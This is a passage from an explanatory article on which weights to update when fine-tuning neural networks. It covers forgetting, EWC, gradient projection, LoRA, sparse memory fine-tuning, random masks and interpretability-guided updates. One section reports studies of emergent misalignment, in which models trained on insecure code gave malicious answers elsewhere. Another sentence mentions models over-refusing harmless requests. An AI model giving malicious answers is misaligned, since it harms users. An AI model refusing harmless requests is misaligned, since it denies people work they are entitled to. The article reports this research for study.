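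They then looked for a better predictor of forgetting, using a network small enough to train many times. It first learned to classify images of clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones, then went on training with the digits alone. The best predictor of how much it forgot about clothing was the KL divergence between the original and new models on the digit task, a measure of how much their output probabilities differed. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the weight change accounted for only 34% to 58%, depending on how they measured it. One of the measures that reached 58% weighted each change by its estimated importance to the old task.

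The spillover formula makes the weak link between weight change and damage to old tasks less surprising. Two updates of equal length can have very different inner products with the slopes of an old input's output, so one may disturb that output far more than the other. The formula does not explain why changes on the *new* task should predict damage to old ones, though in the language models they accounted for 71% of the variation in that damage. Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanism for it either.

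One experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues goes beyond correlation. In the digit task, any even digit counts as a correct label for an image of an even digit, so a network can be fully accurate in many ways. They worked out which correct labels would require the smallest KL divergence from the original network. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The improvement came from choosing better labels, without restricting which weights could change.

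Reinforcement learning seems to lead to a similar choice without anyone planning it, because it trains the model on answers the model already gives some probability to. On the science questions, training on the model's own correct answers preserved earlier abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning. A method that used good and bad answers from other sources preserved them about as poorly as supervised fine-tuning.

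These results are discouraging but not decisive for anyone hoping to reduce forgetting by targeting weights. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't test updates to deliberately chosen weights. They also used models that are small by 2026 standards and left open whether the relationship holds for the largest ones.

### When narrow training has broad effects

An update can make a network forget old abilities, but it can also make new behaviour generalise too widely. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that language models fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this unwanted generalisation emergent misalignment.

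In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the effect as broad but uneven, with some questions bringing out much more misalignment than others. The model's activations on a question before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards, so the unevenness depends partly on what the model had already learned.

They also measured how fine-tuning shifted the activations, and found moderate to high overlap between the shifts for the training prompts and those for the evaluation prompts. We would expect this overlap if both kinds of prompt rely on the same weights, but it doesn't prove that the shared weights cause the misalignment.

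Zhang and colleagues varied the learning schedule for one of the narrow tasks to see whether a model could learn that task and nothing more. They found no strong run that fitted the training data as well and stayed better aligned. If the data doesn't distinguish a narrow lesson from a broad one, the extra information has to come from elsewhere. Some methods supply it by blocking the unwanted feature during training.

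Less dramatic spillover also causes problems. Ren and Sutherland suggest that some hallucinations occur because a fine-tuned model may answer question A with phrases or facts from the answer to question B. They also describe a "squeezing effect" in DPO. When training lowers the probability of an answer that is already very unlikely, most of the freed probability goes to the most likely answer, and nearly all the others become less likely. If training goes on too long, even the better answer of a pair can become less likely. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies their formula to over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests. It tracks only the first token of each answer to keep the calculation manageable.

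### Why overlapping updates help learning

If each example changed only its own weights, a network could memorise its training data but would not learn what the examples have in common. A network is useful mostly because it can respond to new inputs, which requires that an update for one example also change its outputs for others.

In *Coherent Gradients*, Chatterjee (2020) proposed that gradient descent finds common patterns because it adds up the gradients of many examples. Similar examples have similar gradients, so their shared components reinforce one another in the sum, while components specific to one example do not. Each weight changes in proportion to the total gradient, so training favours changes that help many examples at once.

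The three-weight model shows this if both outputs are too high by 1. The gradient for x is (1, 1, 0), the gradient for x′ is (0, 1, 1), and their sum is (1, 2, 1). The shared weight changes twice as much as either of the others, and with a learning rate of 0.1, each output falls by 0.3 instead of the 0.2 it would fall from its own gradient alone. Freezing the shared weight here would remove the most useful part of the update.

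The effect grows quickly with the number of examples. To first order, the loss falls in proportion to the squared length of the total gradient. If 100 examples have gradients of equal length that point in unrelated directions, that squared length is 100 times that of a single gradient, but if they all point in the same direction, it is 10,000 times as large.

Chatterjee tested the idea on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, by shuffling 25% to 100% of the labels. Wrong labels leave the examples with less in common, so their gradients should agree less. The network eventually learned every training label in all versions, but it took longer when more labels were shuffled. Within a partly shuffled set, it learned the correctly labelled images first. Those images also contributed more to the early fall in the loss, although Chatterjee describes one measurement of this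 as "somewhat significant but not overwhelmingly so".

A follow-up, *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022), considers a more selective rule that replaces the average of the examples' gradients with their median for each weight. If each example's gradient has its own component and one shared with all the others, the median keeps the shared component and drops the individual ones. If the gradients share nothing, the median drops everything, and the model learns nothing instead of memorising. This is a targeted update in a sense, but it keeps the part of the gradient that a method for avoiding interference would tend to remove.

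The larger step in shared directions can't be the whole explanation for generalisation. Chatterjee's experiments used plain SGD, whereas Adam and Muon make weak components of the gradient almost as large as strong ones, and models trained with Adam generalise too. Chatterjee and Zielinski later found evidence of a connection between gradient agreement and generalisation, but called it "complicated" (quoted in *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior*, 2022). One complication is that a few difficult examples strongly influence the gradient once the network has learned the ordinary ones.

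### A network designed for local updates

In 1975, James Albus proposed the cerebellar model articulation controller (CMAC), a robot-control network inspired by the cerebellum and designed to keep each update local. It uses several overlapping grids to divide the space of possible inputs into boxes, and each box has one weight. An input falls into one box in each grid, and the output is the sum of those boxes' weights. Training on that input changes only those weights, each by a fraction of the error.

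The three-weight model behaves like a small part of a CMAC with two grids. Each input activates two boxes, and x and x′ share one of them, so x′ gets half the correction made for x. A CMAC generalises only to close neighbours, because an input further away would share no boxes with x and its output would not change.

The drawback is that memory use grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If each grid divides every input dimension into 10 intervals, two inputs require 100 boxes per grid and ten inputs require 10 billion. Designers can save memory by mapping many boxes onto the same stored weight, but then unrelated inputs share weights again. A CMAC also can't generalize to distant parts of the input space, so it has to learn the same rule again in each region where it holds.

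Some designs fall in between. In 1991, Robert French argued that catastrophic forgetting comes from overlap between the hidden activations of different inputs. He proposed "activation sharpening", which makes the most active hidden units slightly more active and the rest slightly less, so that each input relies on fewer units. This reduces interference, but by the same formula it should also reduce how much training on one input helps the network with others.

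### Do brains make more selective changes?

People can usually learn something new without abruptly forgetting what they already knew, which has led some neuroscientists to doubt that brains learn by backpropagation. Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) propose an alternative, prospective configuration, in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*.

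In one example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but doesn't hear the water, perhaps because of an ear injury. Backpropagation would correct the wrong expectation partly by weakening connections that both expectations depend on, so next time the bear would also expect less of a salmon smell. In prospective configuration, neural activity changes before the connections do. The neurons settle into a pattern that predicts the sound correctly but would make the smell prediction too weak. Learning then strengthens the connections to the smell neurons to compensate.

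The last row of the table shows the same idea, with the third weight rising to protect x′. Prospective configuration has more selective effects, but not because it changes fewer connections.

In simulations, Song and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method and found that prospective configuration usually did better than backpropagation. When they trained networks alternately on two sets of clothing categories, those using prospective configuration forgot less of one set while learning the other. Prospective configuration also had a clear advantage when the network updated its weights after every example, whereas backpropagation depended more on averaging over a batch. The networks were small, and the image and control tasks were simple. The settling phase also takes a lot of computation, although Song and colleagues cite a variant that runs about as fast as backpropagation.

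Other work on similar tasks reaches similar conclusions. *Predictive Coding Networks and Inference Learning* (2024), a survey, links the gains in continual learning to the method's sensitivity to the curvature of the loss, which plain gradient descent ignores. *Neuroscience-Inspired Memory Replay for Continual Learning* (2025) compared two systems that rehearse earlier material, one based on backpropagation and the other on predictive coding, a type of network that follows prospective configuration. It reports that the predictive coding system retained tasks 15.3% better on average but needed more computation per example.

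The evidence from people is less direct. Song and colleagues reanalysed data from a gambling task with two options, where one was more likely to pay when the other was less likely to. Brain scans suggested that after an unrewarded choice, people expected less from that option and more from the other. A very small network reproduced this with prospective configuration but not with backpropagation. Here a good learner also updates its expectation about the option it did not choose, so the advantage comes from useful spillover rather than reduced spillover. The theory can account for the behaviour, but the result doesn't show which synapses changed.

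Other researchers still think the cortex may use something close to backpropagation. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* presents a model in which error signals push neural activity towards the target with adjustable strength. The model learns in a way similar to backpropagation when the push is weak, and from target activity when it is strong. Song and colleagues describe a similar connection in their networks, where changing the weights after only the first few steps of settling gives the same update as backpropagation.

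## Can the right weights be chosen without understanding the network?

The gradient for one example doesn't show which weights the network's other answers depend on. Several methods estimate this using simple measurements, without determining what any weight does. They measure how sensitive old answers are to each weight, how often the network uses it on old data, or just how large it is.

### Elastic weight consolidation

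Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) makes a weight harder to move the more it matters for an earlier task. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced it in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). After training on the old task, one records each weight's value, wᵢ*, and estimates its importance, Fᵢ. Training on the new task then minimises

L(w) = L_new(w) + (λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

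The added term pulls each weight back towards its old value, like a spring whose stiffness is λ times that weight's importance.

To estimate Fᵢ, researchers run old examples through the network, take the slope of the correct answer's log-probability with respect to the weight, square it, and average the squares over the examples. These averages form the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. The slopes are squared because, at the end of training, they roughly cancel across examples, so their plain average would be near zero even for a weight on which many answers depend. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), 200 images were enough for a stable estimate. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) still defines importance this way.

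Suppose the new loss is half of (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², so the two weights need to add up to 1, and both start at 0. Plain gradient descent would move each to 0.5. Now let λ be 1 and the importances 10 and 0.1. Training stops where the pull of the new loss, which is the same on both weights, balances each spring:

1 − w₁ − w₂ = 10 w₁ = 0.1 w₂

The solution is w₁ ≈ 0.009 and w₂ ≈ 0.901. The unimportant weight moves 100 times as far as the important one, and the penalty is about 0.04, compared with 1.26 if both weights had moved to 0.5. The weights add up to 0.91, so the new task is not quite solved. With λ at 10, they would add up to about 0.5.

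EWC leaves every weight free to move. Both weights start at their old values, where the penalty has no effect, so the first step moves them equally. The penalty starts to pull them back only after they have moved.

EWC penalizes changes to each weight separately, so it ignores combinations of weights. In the three-weight model, the output for x′ is the sum of the second and third weights. Suppose a new input uses only the second weight and its output is too high by 1. With λ and both importances at 1, EWC lowers the second weight by 0.5 and leaves the third alone. This makes only half the correction and lowers the output for x′ by 0.5. Lowering the second weight by 1 and raising the third by 1 would have made the full correction without changing the output for x′.

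Kirkpatrick and colleagues derived EWC's penalty for two tasks, and *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) notes that other researchers have questioned its use for longer sequences of tasks. Experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues suggest a further limit, because a measure much like the penalty, which scaled each weight's change by the weight's importance, predicted forgetting less well than the change in the network's outputs did.

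### Projecting an update away from protected directions

Gradient projection does take combinations of weights into account. It removes the part of the update that would change a protected answer. If g is the gradient for the new example and u is the list of slopes for the protected output, the projected gradient is

g′ = g − (g · u / u · u) u

For the new input above, g is (0, 1, 0) and u is (0, 1, 1), so g′ is (0, 0.5, −0.5). A step along g′ lowers the second weight and raises the third by the same amount, so the output for x′ doesn't change. For the earlier input x, g is (1, 1, 0) and g′ is (1, 0.5, −0.5), which has the same proportions as the shortest harmless step in the table of the three-weight model.

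Protecting many answers this way requires storing, for each answer, one slope for every weight in the network. A version that needs less storage works layer by layer. A layer's sums are its weight matrix times the incoming activations. If every row of the change to that matrix is at right angles to the incoming activations that old inputs produce, the layer's sums for those inputs stay exactly the same.

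Projection can run out of directions for new learning. A layer that receives 1,000 activations has only 1,000 independent directions, and new updates can't use the protected ones. Projection also keeps old answers fixed even where the new training would have improved them.

### LoRA trains few numbers but can change every weight

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a widely used way to fine-tune a large model cheaply. It freezes a layer's weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes

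W₀x + BAx

A has r rows and B has r columns, where r, the rank, is small. If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, A and B together have 65,536, or 0.4% as many. After training, one can add BA to W₀ and use the model as before.

LoRA therefore restricts the form of the update and trains few numbers, but the update is usually dense. Multiplying a column of three nonzero numbers by a row of three gives nine nonzero entries, and in the larger example, 65,536 trained numbers can change all 16.8 million weights. A mask restricts which weights change. If it trains 65,536 scattered entries, only those entries change, but the update can have a rank as high as 4,096.

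LoRA has no step for finding update directions that preserve the model's old answers. Its low rank limits the damage somewhat, because the update can respond to only r patterns in the layer's input, but it also limits what the model can learn. Dan Biderman and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained with LoRA learn less and forget less than models trained with full fine-tuning.

### Choosing memory slots by how often they are used

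In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues chose which weights to update by comparing how often new and old data use them. Their model has a memory layer, a large table of slots that replaces one of the feed-forward layers. Each slot has a key and a value, both lists of trainable numbers. For each token, the layer computes a query, finds the keys that match it best, and outputs a weighted average of their values. Like Albus's CMAC, the layer uses only a few stored entries for any input, but it learns which ones to use.

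Their model had 1.3 billion weights before they added the memory, a table with a million slots. For each token, the model read 32 slots in each of four parallel lookups. Although each token used so few slots, training every slot read for a batch still caused forgetting. Some slots seem to serve general purposes, such as grammar, and the model reads them for nearly every text.

To find the slots specific to a new fact, Lin and colleagues borrowed TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find the words that distinguish one document from others. A slot's score is

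(share of this batch's reads that go to the slot) × log((N + 1) / (n + 1))

N is the number of background batches, here 1,000 batches of ordinary pretraining text, and n is the number of those that read the slot. Suppose one slot gets 1% of the reads in a batch but appears in all 1,000 background batches. Its score is 0.01 × log 1, which is zero. Another slot gets 0.2% of the reads but appears in only nine background batches, so its score is 0.002 × log 100.1, or about 0.009. At each step, the method updates only the values of the highest-scoring slots and freezes the rest of the model, so it trains the second slot but not the first.

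In the main test, the model learned 1,000 facts from the quiz dataset TriviaQA, one at a time, from batches of 64 paraphrases. Updating 500 slots per step was enough. Lin and colleagues measured forgetting with NaturalQuestions, another set of factual questions. Scores on it fell by 89% after full fine-tuning and 71% after LoRA, but by only 11% after sparse memory fine-tuning, even though the model learned the new facts at least as well. When the model learned from 1,824 Wikipedia passages, sparse memory fine-tuning again caused much less forgetting for the same amount of learning.

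The scoring rule contributed to this result. When Lin and colleagues ranked slots by the number of reads alone, the model learned about as much but forgot more. With only 50 slots per step, it also learned less. Forgetting also increased when they took the background batches from the new facts, because the updates no longer avoided slots that the model uses for other text.

The main comparison isn't quite even, because the baselines used AdamW and sparse memory fine-tuning used SGD. Lin and colleagues chose the better optimiser for each method, and they report that sparse memory fine-tuning also forgot less when all three methods used AdamW. With SGD, the baselines forgot less than they did with AdamW, but they also learned less. LoRA's best run scored 0.58 on the new facts and 0.09 on NaturalQuestions, where runs that learned almost nothing scored 0.14. Full fine-tuning reached 0.65 on the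 new facts and 0.01 on NaturalQuestions. Sparse memory fine-tuning scored above 0.7 on the new facts. The optimiser therefore explains part of the gap but probably not most of it.

It is less clear how far the result extends. Lin and colleagues tested only factual learning, and they acknowledge that a model could look up documents instead. Their model was small and had its memory layer from the start of pretraining. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models that were pretrained without them, and also reports fast learning with little forgetting. In its experiments, a score based on KL divergence improved retention over TF-IDF when the training signal was weak.

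### When a random choice works just as well

If a statistic finds the right weights, training them should work better than training the same number of randomly chosen ones. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, showed that random selection can be a strong baseline. They drew a random mask over the attention layers' query and value matrices, kept it fixed, and trained only the selected weights. They tested this with three OPT language models on eleven language tasks, using 1,000 training examples per task. The table gives the average scores.

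| Method | OPT-125m | OPT-1.3b | OPT-13b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 62.4 | 70.2 | 75.8 |
| LoRA | 62.0 | 70.8 | 75.9 |
| Random mask, 0.1% of weights | 62.1 | 70.9 | 75.8 |
| Random mask, 0.01% | 60.6 | 70.3 | 76.1 |
| Random mask, 0.001% | 57.0 | 66.7 | 75.2 |

In the largest model, training about 130,000 randomly chosen weights out of 13 billion worked nearly as well as training all of them. The same fraction of the smallest model was only about 1,250 weights, and its score dropped by five points.

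Earlier researchers had treated random masks as a weak baseline, but Xu and Zhang attribute the masks' poor results to learning rates that were too low. Their sparsest masks worked best at rates of up to 0.1, which made other methods diverge. When fewer weights can move, each has to move further. For example, if an output has a slope of 1 for each of 100 weights and needs to change by 1, each weight has to move by 0.01 if all of them can move, but by 1 if only one can. Xu and Zhang also found that the loss curves less when fewer weights can move, so the larger steps remain stable. Comparing a chosen mask with a random one at the same untuned learning rate may therefore be a poor test of whether the choice helped.

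These tasks were fairly easy and had little data. When Xu and Zhang used the full training set for a reading-comprehension task, OPT-1.3b scored 81.2 with full fine-tuning, 80.1 with 0.1% of the weights trained and 72.2 with 0.001%. They measured only performance on the new task, so their results don't show whether random masks cause more forgetting than chosen ones.

### When the choice matters

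Sehanobish and Lovering (2026), in *Not How Many, But Which*, found that the answer depends on the type of training. They started with LoRA, froze A at its random initial values, and trained only k entries of B, usually 10,000 to 100,000. They chose these entries either at random or by one of two scores. One score was the size of the average gradient over a few dozen examples. The other was the average squared gradient, which EWC uses to measure importance. EWC computes it on old data to decide which weights to protect, while they computed it on new data to decide which entries to train.

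B starts at zero, so at first A gets no gradient and training it would waste part of the budget. Each entry of B multiplies a whole row of A and adds the result to a row of the weight matrix, so training even one entry changes thousands of weights. The experiment so compares different choices of which numbers to train, not which weights to change.

They tested supervised fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions with example answers, and reinforcement learning with GRPO on mathematics problems. The table shows some of their results as percentages of correct answers, with the Alpaca scores averaged over seven benchmarks.

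| Training and model | Before training | Random entries | Best by average gradient | Best by squared gradient | Full LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53.0 | 61.6 | 61.9 | 62.1 | 62.4 |
| Supervised, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.9 | 71.1 | 71.4 | 71.5 | 71.5 |
| GRPO, Qwen2.5-1.5B, school mathematics | 9.5 | 9.8 | 64.2 | 63.2 | 62.8 |
| GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B, school mathematics | 79.3 | 79.6 | 85.2 | 86.3 | 87.6 |
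| GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B, competition mathematics | 53.6 | 55.2 | 74.8 | 76.0 | 74.6 |
| GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, competition mathematics | 43.6 | 50.2 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 50.8 |

Under supervised fine-tuning, training random entries came within a point of full LoRA on both models. Under GRPO, the Qwen models learned almost nothing when random entries were trained, while training an equal number of chosen entries matched or nearly matched full LoRA. The results on a harder science test are unclear. Sehanobish and Lovering write that chosen entries beat random ones by 10 points, but their table shows chosen entries 2 points ahead on one score and 10 points behind on the other.

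They attribute the difference to how steady the gradient is. In supervised fine-tuning, gradients at different steps pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.61 to 0.85 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Under GRPO, the similarity was between −0.03 and 0.04. Over 100 equal steps, a weight whose slope keeps its sign moves 100 steps from its starting point, whereas one whose slope changes sign at random typically ends up about 10 steps away. Most weights under GRPO behave in the second way, so a random selection contains few that make steady progress.

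Xu and Zhang's result raises the objection that a random mask may simply need a higher learning rate. Sehanobish and Lovering partly answer it with their finding that the random entries moved about as far in total as the chosen ones, but the model's predictions barely changed. Training more random entries didn't help either.

The steadiness of the gradient may not be the whole explanation. The squared-gradient score can be high for an entry whose slope is large but keeps changing sign, yet it worked as well as the other score. Both scores favoured the same places, mainly the first five layers and the matrices that write attention and feed-forward results back into the model's main stream of activations. Choosing entries at random from only those places would test whether location is enough. The exact entries selected depended on A's random values, but the layers and types of matrix did not.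 Sehanobish and Lovering call the selected set a "circuit", but they don't claim that it carries out an identifiable computation.

Choosing weights at random may fail mainly in base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. In the instruction-trained Llama model in the table, randomly chosen entries gave nearly the full improvement on competition mathematics but lowered the score on school mathematics. Sehanobish and Lovering also cite John Morris and colleagues, who made reinforcement learning work on instruction-trained models with random projections and as few as 13 trainable numbers.

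A previous training run can also show which weights to update. Mukherjee and colleagues retrained only the weights that had changed during ordinary reinforcement learning and got almost the same model. This shows that the other weights didn't need to change, but finding the right ones took a full training run.

### Small weights

The size of a weight is an even simpler criterion, since it requires no gradient. Zhou, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Small Weights*, noticed that during fine-tuning the largest gradients tend to belong to small weights. They think large weights hold much of what the model learned in pretraining, so changing small ones should do less damage. Their optimiser, NanoAdam, applies Adam only to the smallest weights and updates the selection periodically.

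On a sentiment task with BERT, a small language model, training the smallest weights gave the best accuracy, random weights came next, and the largest weights did worst. Training the smallest weights also gave better accuracy than training those with the largest gradients, after Zhou and colleagues had tuned the learning rate for both. The GRPO results, where selecting by gradient worked well, need not conflict with this, because all the entries of B start at zero and could not have been ranked by size.

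Zhou and colleagues tested forgetting by training image models first on CIFAR-10, a set of images of everyday objects, and then on photographs of flowers. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model and optimiser | Objects, before flowers | Flowers | Objects, after flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Large, AdamW | 99.3 | 92.5 | 98.6 |
| ViT-Large, NanoAdam | 99.4 | 98.1 | 99.4 |
| ResNet101, AdamW | 97.7 | 53.0 | 29.6 |
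| ResNet101, NanoAdam | 96.3 | 81.5 | 83.8 |

The difference in ResNet101 is large, but the network trained with AdamW also learned the flowers badly, which suggests that AdamW's settings were poorly suited to the task. In ViT-Large, which learned well with both optimisers, AdamW caused only 0.7 points of forgetting.

Selecting weights by size has the same weakness as selecting them by gradient, because rescaling a ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights can change which ones count as small without changing what the network computes. Selecting by size must therefore depend on how training usually distributes weight sizes across a network.

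### Changing as few weights as possible

In *Budgeted Gradient Descent*, a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, Banerjee (2024) looked for the smallest set of weights that could be changed to correct a single mistake. Banerjee trained two networks on handwritten digits only briefly, so that they still misclassified several hundred images. For each of these images, the method picks a few weights at random, favoring those with larger gradients, and changes them in large steps that account for the loss's curvature. It adds or swaps weights until the network classifies the image correctly, then undoes any unnecessary changes.

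The method corrected every image. In AlexNet, the larger network, it changed on average about two weights in ten million. But the smallest change was not the least harmful. AlexNet's test accuracy fell by an average of 9 percentage points per correction, compared with 21 points for one gradient step on all the weights, 7 for a step on one layer, and 6 for a method that changed more weights in order of gradient size. (The one-layer step corrected only 70% of the images, so the comparison is rough.)

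When Banerjee corrected the images one after another without resetting the network, AlexNet held up well for about the first 100, but then its training loss rose sharply. In both networks, a version that made smaller changes, usually to more weights, preserved accuracy better than any other method. This fits the three-weight model, where confining a correction to fewer weights made the step longer.

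Banerjee also tried avoiding weights to which the training data was especially sensitive, a strict version of the idea behind EWC. This prevented the sharp rise in training loss, but AlexNet then learned fewer of the new images and its accuracy fell further. Random selection corrected no images within 20 rounds. This doesn't contradict Xu and Zhang's result, because their random masks allowed far more weights to change and they trained on 1,000 examples.

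### What a mask saves

Masks mainly save memory, because Adam's two running averages triple the number of values to store for each trained weight. With 7 billion weights and 4 bytes per average, the averages need 56 gigabytes. If only a fixed 1% of the weights are trainable, the averages need 0.56 gigabytes, plus about 0.28 gigabytes to record which weights those are. Zhou and colleagues measured total memory use of 18.2 gigabytes with AdamW on OPT-1.3b and 11.6 gigabytes with NanoAdam. The total saving was proportionally smaller than the saving on the averages because training also has to store the model and the activations for the backward pass.

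The finished update is small too. Sehanobish and Lovering needed less than 40 kilobytes to store 10,000 trained entries, about 4,000 times less than for a full LoRA update. One copy of a model could therefore serve many tasks, with a small file of changes for each. EWC instead increases memory use, because it stores an old value and an importance score for every weight.

Masks save much less arithmetic. For each token, an ordinary layer needs about three multiplications per weight: one in the forward pass, one to pass the error signal back to earlier layers, and one to get the weight's gradient. Freezing a weight removes only the last, because the network still uses the weight and errors still have to pass through it. A mask that freezes nearly every weight therefore saves at most about a third of the arithmetic, unless all the trainable weights are in late layers and the backward pass can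 stop early.

A scattered mask usually saves less than that. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, and picking out individual entries breaks up the blocks, so it is often quicker to compute the full gradient and discard most of it. Zhou and colleagues found that NanoAdam took about as long to run as AdamW.

Larger savings require a regular structure. LoRA avoids most of the gradient multiplications because the matrices it trains, A and B, are small and dense. A memory layer reduces the work in both the forward and backward passes because each token reads only a few slots, but this kind of fine-tuning requires a model that already has such a layer.

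## What would interpretability have to tell us before it could direct an update?

A score such as the squared gradient can rank weights without showing what any of them does. Interpretability could in principle identify their functions. If researchers knew which weights handle French and which handle brackets, they could correct a model's French without changing how it handles brackets. The table lists what such a targeted update requires.

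| Requirement | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| A description of weights, not only of activations | Training changes weights, so a label for an activation doesn't show what to change |
| Evidence that the weights cause the behaviour | The update may change weights that are merely active at the same time |
| An account of what else the weights do, across all inputs | The update may damage answers that nobody checked |
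| A prediction of what changing the weights will do | The update may be in the right place but have the wrong sign or size |
| Validity after training has moved the weights | Later steps may follow an outdated description |
| A cost low enough for repeated use | Ordinary training on more data may be a better use of the computation |

### From a feature to its share of the gradient

Most interpretability research describes activations. For a single layer, a little algebra turns such a description into a description of the update. Suppose the layer's input x is a sum of features, where dₖ is the direction of feature k and cₖ is its strength:

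x = Σₖ cₖ dₖ

In matrix notation, the gradient of the layer's weight matrix W (each incoming activation times each error signal δ) is δxᵀ, where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Replacing x with the sum gives one term per feature:

∂L/∂W = Σₖ cₖ (δ dₖᵀ)

One can then keep some terms, drop the others and update the weights with what is left.

Suppose a unit has two incoming weights and its input contains two features. French text has the direction (1, 0), and an open bracket has the direction (0.2, 0.98). If French is present at strength 2 and the bracket at strength 1, the activations are (2.2, 0.98). With an error signal of 1, the gradient for the weights is also (2.2, 0.98), of which French contributes (2, 0) and the bracket (0.2, 0.98). An update meant to correct only the unit's response to French would keep only the (2, 0).

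The algebra does not show which terms to keep. A feature's term is large when the feature is strongly present, whether or not the feature contributed to the error. The filtered update also usually changes many weights, because a feature's direction normally involves many units.

### How much leaks to other features

With a learning rate of 0.1, the French term changes the two weights by −0.2 and 0. This lowers the unit's response to French at strength 1 by 0.2. It also lowers the response to a bracket at strength 1 by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, even though we dropped the bracket's term, because the cosine between the two directions is 0.2. In general, if all directions have length 1, an update for feature k changes the response to feature j by the change in the response to k times the cosine between their directions.

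The table compares this with other updates.

| Update | Changes to the two weights | Response to French | Response to bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | −0.22, −0.098 | −0.22 | −0.14 |
| French term only | −0.2, 0 | −0.2 | −0.04 |
| French term, adjusted to protect the bracket | −0.2, 0.041 | −0.2 | 0 |
| The same adjusted gradient, after Adam's first step | −0.2, 0.2 | −0.2 | +0.16 |

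The third row's adjustment is the same kind of compensation that protected x′ in the three-weight model. Adam breaks this compensation by giving both weights steps of equal size, so any such filter has to come after the optimiser's rescaling.

Superposition limits compensation because the layer can run out of independent directions, as it can under gradient projection. If a layer with 1,000 incoming activations represents 5,000 features that fill all of its directions, any update to the layer will change its response to at least one feature. One can protect some features, but only by letting the update change the response to others.

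Small leaks can also add up. In a layer with 4,096 incoming activations, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/64. If an input has 50 unrelated features at strength 1, their leaks mostly cancel and total about 11% of the intended change. If all 50 cosines had the same sign, the total would be 78%.

The directions may well not be random. Gong, Lai and colleagues report in *Signal in the Noise* that the odd combinations of meanings in language models' neurons follow stable associations that recur across architectures and training methods. Leaks could then concentrate on particular features instead of cancelling, and a person might not think to check those features.

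### What sparse autoencoders provide

The filter needs a list of features, which researchers usually find with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that they train one for each layer, as a separate module attached to a frozen model. The SAE converts the layer's activations into a much longer list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes using many features at once. The trained SAE provides the feature strengths and directions in the form the filter needs.

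However, the reconstruction is never exact, and the part of the input it misses adds a gradient term that belongs to no feature. Keeping that term allows an unexplained change, but dropping it discards part of what the model could learn from the example.

Researchers can test whether a feature affects a model's answers by changing the feature's strength. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) reports that Anthropic found millions of features in its model Claude Sonnet and amplified or suppressed some of them to see how the answers changed. Such tests provide causal evidence about activations, but they don't identify the weights that produce a feature or those that respond to it.

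A more basic difficulty is that the features found depend on who looks for them. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that different teams mapping the same model got different results. Features also turned out vaguer than their labels: one that seemed to mean "God" might respond to anything vaguely religious, or to text with no apparent connection. If two SAEs divide the same input differently, dropping "the French feature" gives a different update for each, and the algebra doesn't show which is better.

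SAEs have other critics. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin writes that they reconstruct activations well but consistently fail to separate mixed meanings, though he is proposing a rival method. According to *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on a Stanford website, SAEs do worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for controlling what models write.

SAEs may not be necessary for finding a sparse description. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the neurons in feed-forward layers represent features as sparsely as SAEs do, and used these neurons to trace circuits. Targeting neurons would be simpler because each one already has its own incoming and outgoing weights.

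### Describing the weights directly

Parameter decomposition starts with the weights instead of the activations. Dan Braun and colleagues proposed one method in 2025, and Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues followed with *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, which the interpretability company Goodfire posted that June. These methods write a network's weights as a sum of components:

W = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …

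Parameter decomposition methods train a set of components to add up to the network's original weights, with as few as possible mattering for any one input. A later version builds them from rank-one matrices, each connecting one input pattern to one output pattern. A targeted update could strengthen, weaken or redirect a single component, even if it overlaps with others in every individual weight.

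*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) raises the concern that the components, which are themselves trained, might reflect the decomposition's objective rather than what the model computes. Researchers must also choose how to group the rank-one pieces into larger mechanisms. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, grouping pieces by whether they were active together worked better on a small test network than grouping them by their effect on the output's gradients, which Mayner had expected to work best. The experiment also included a language model, but it had only 67 million weights.

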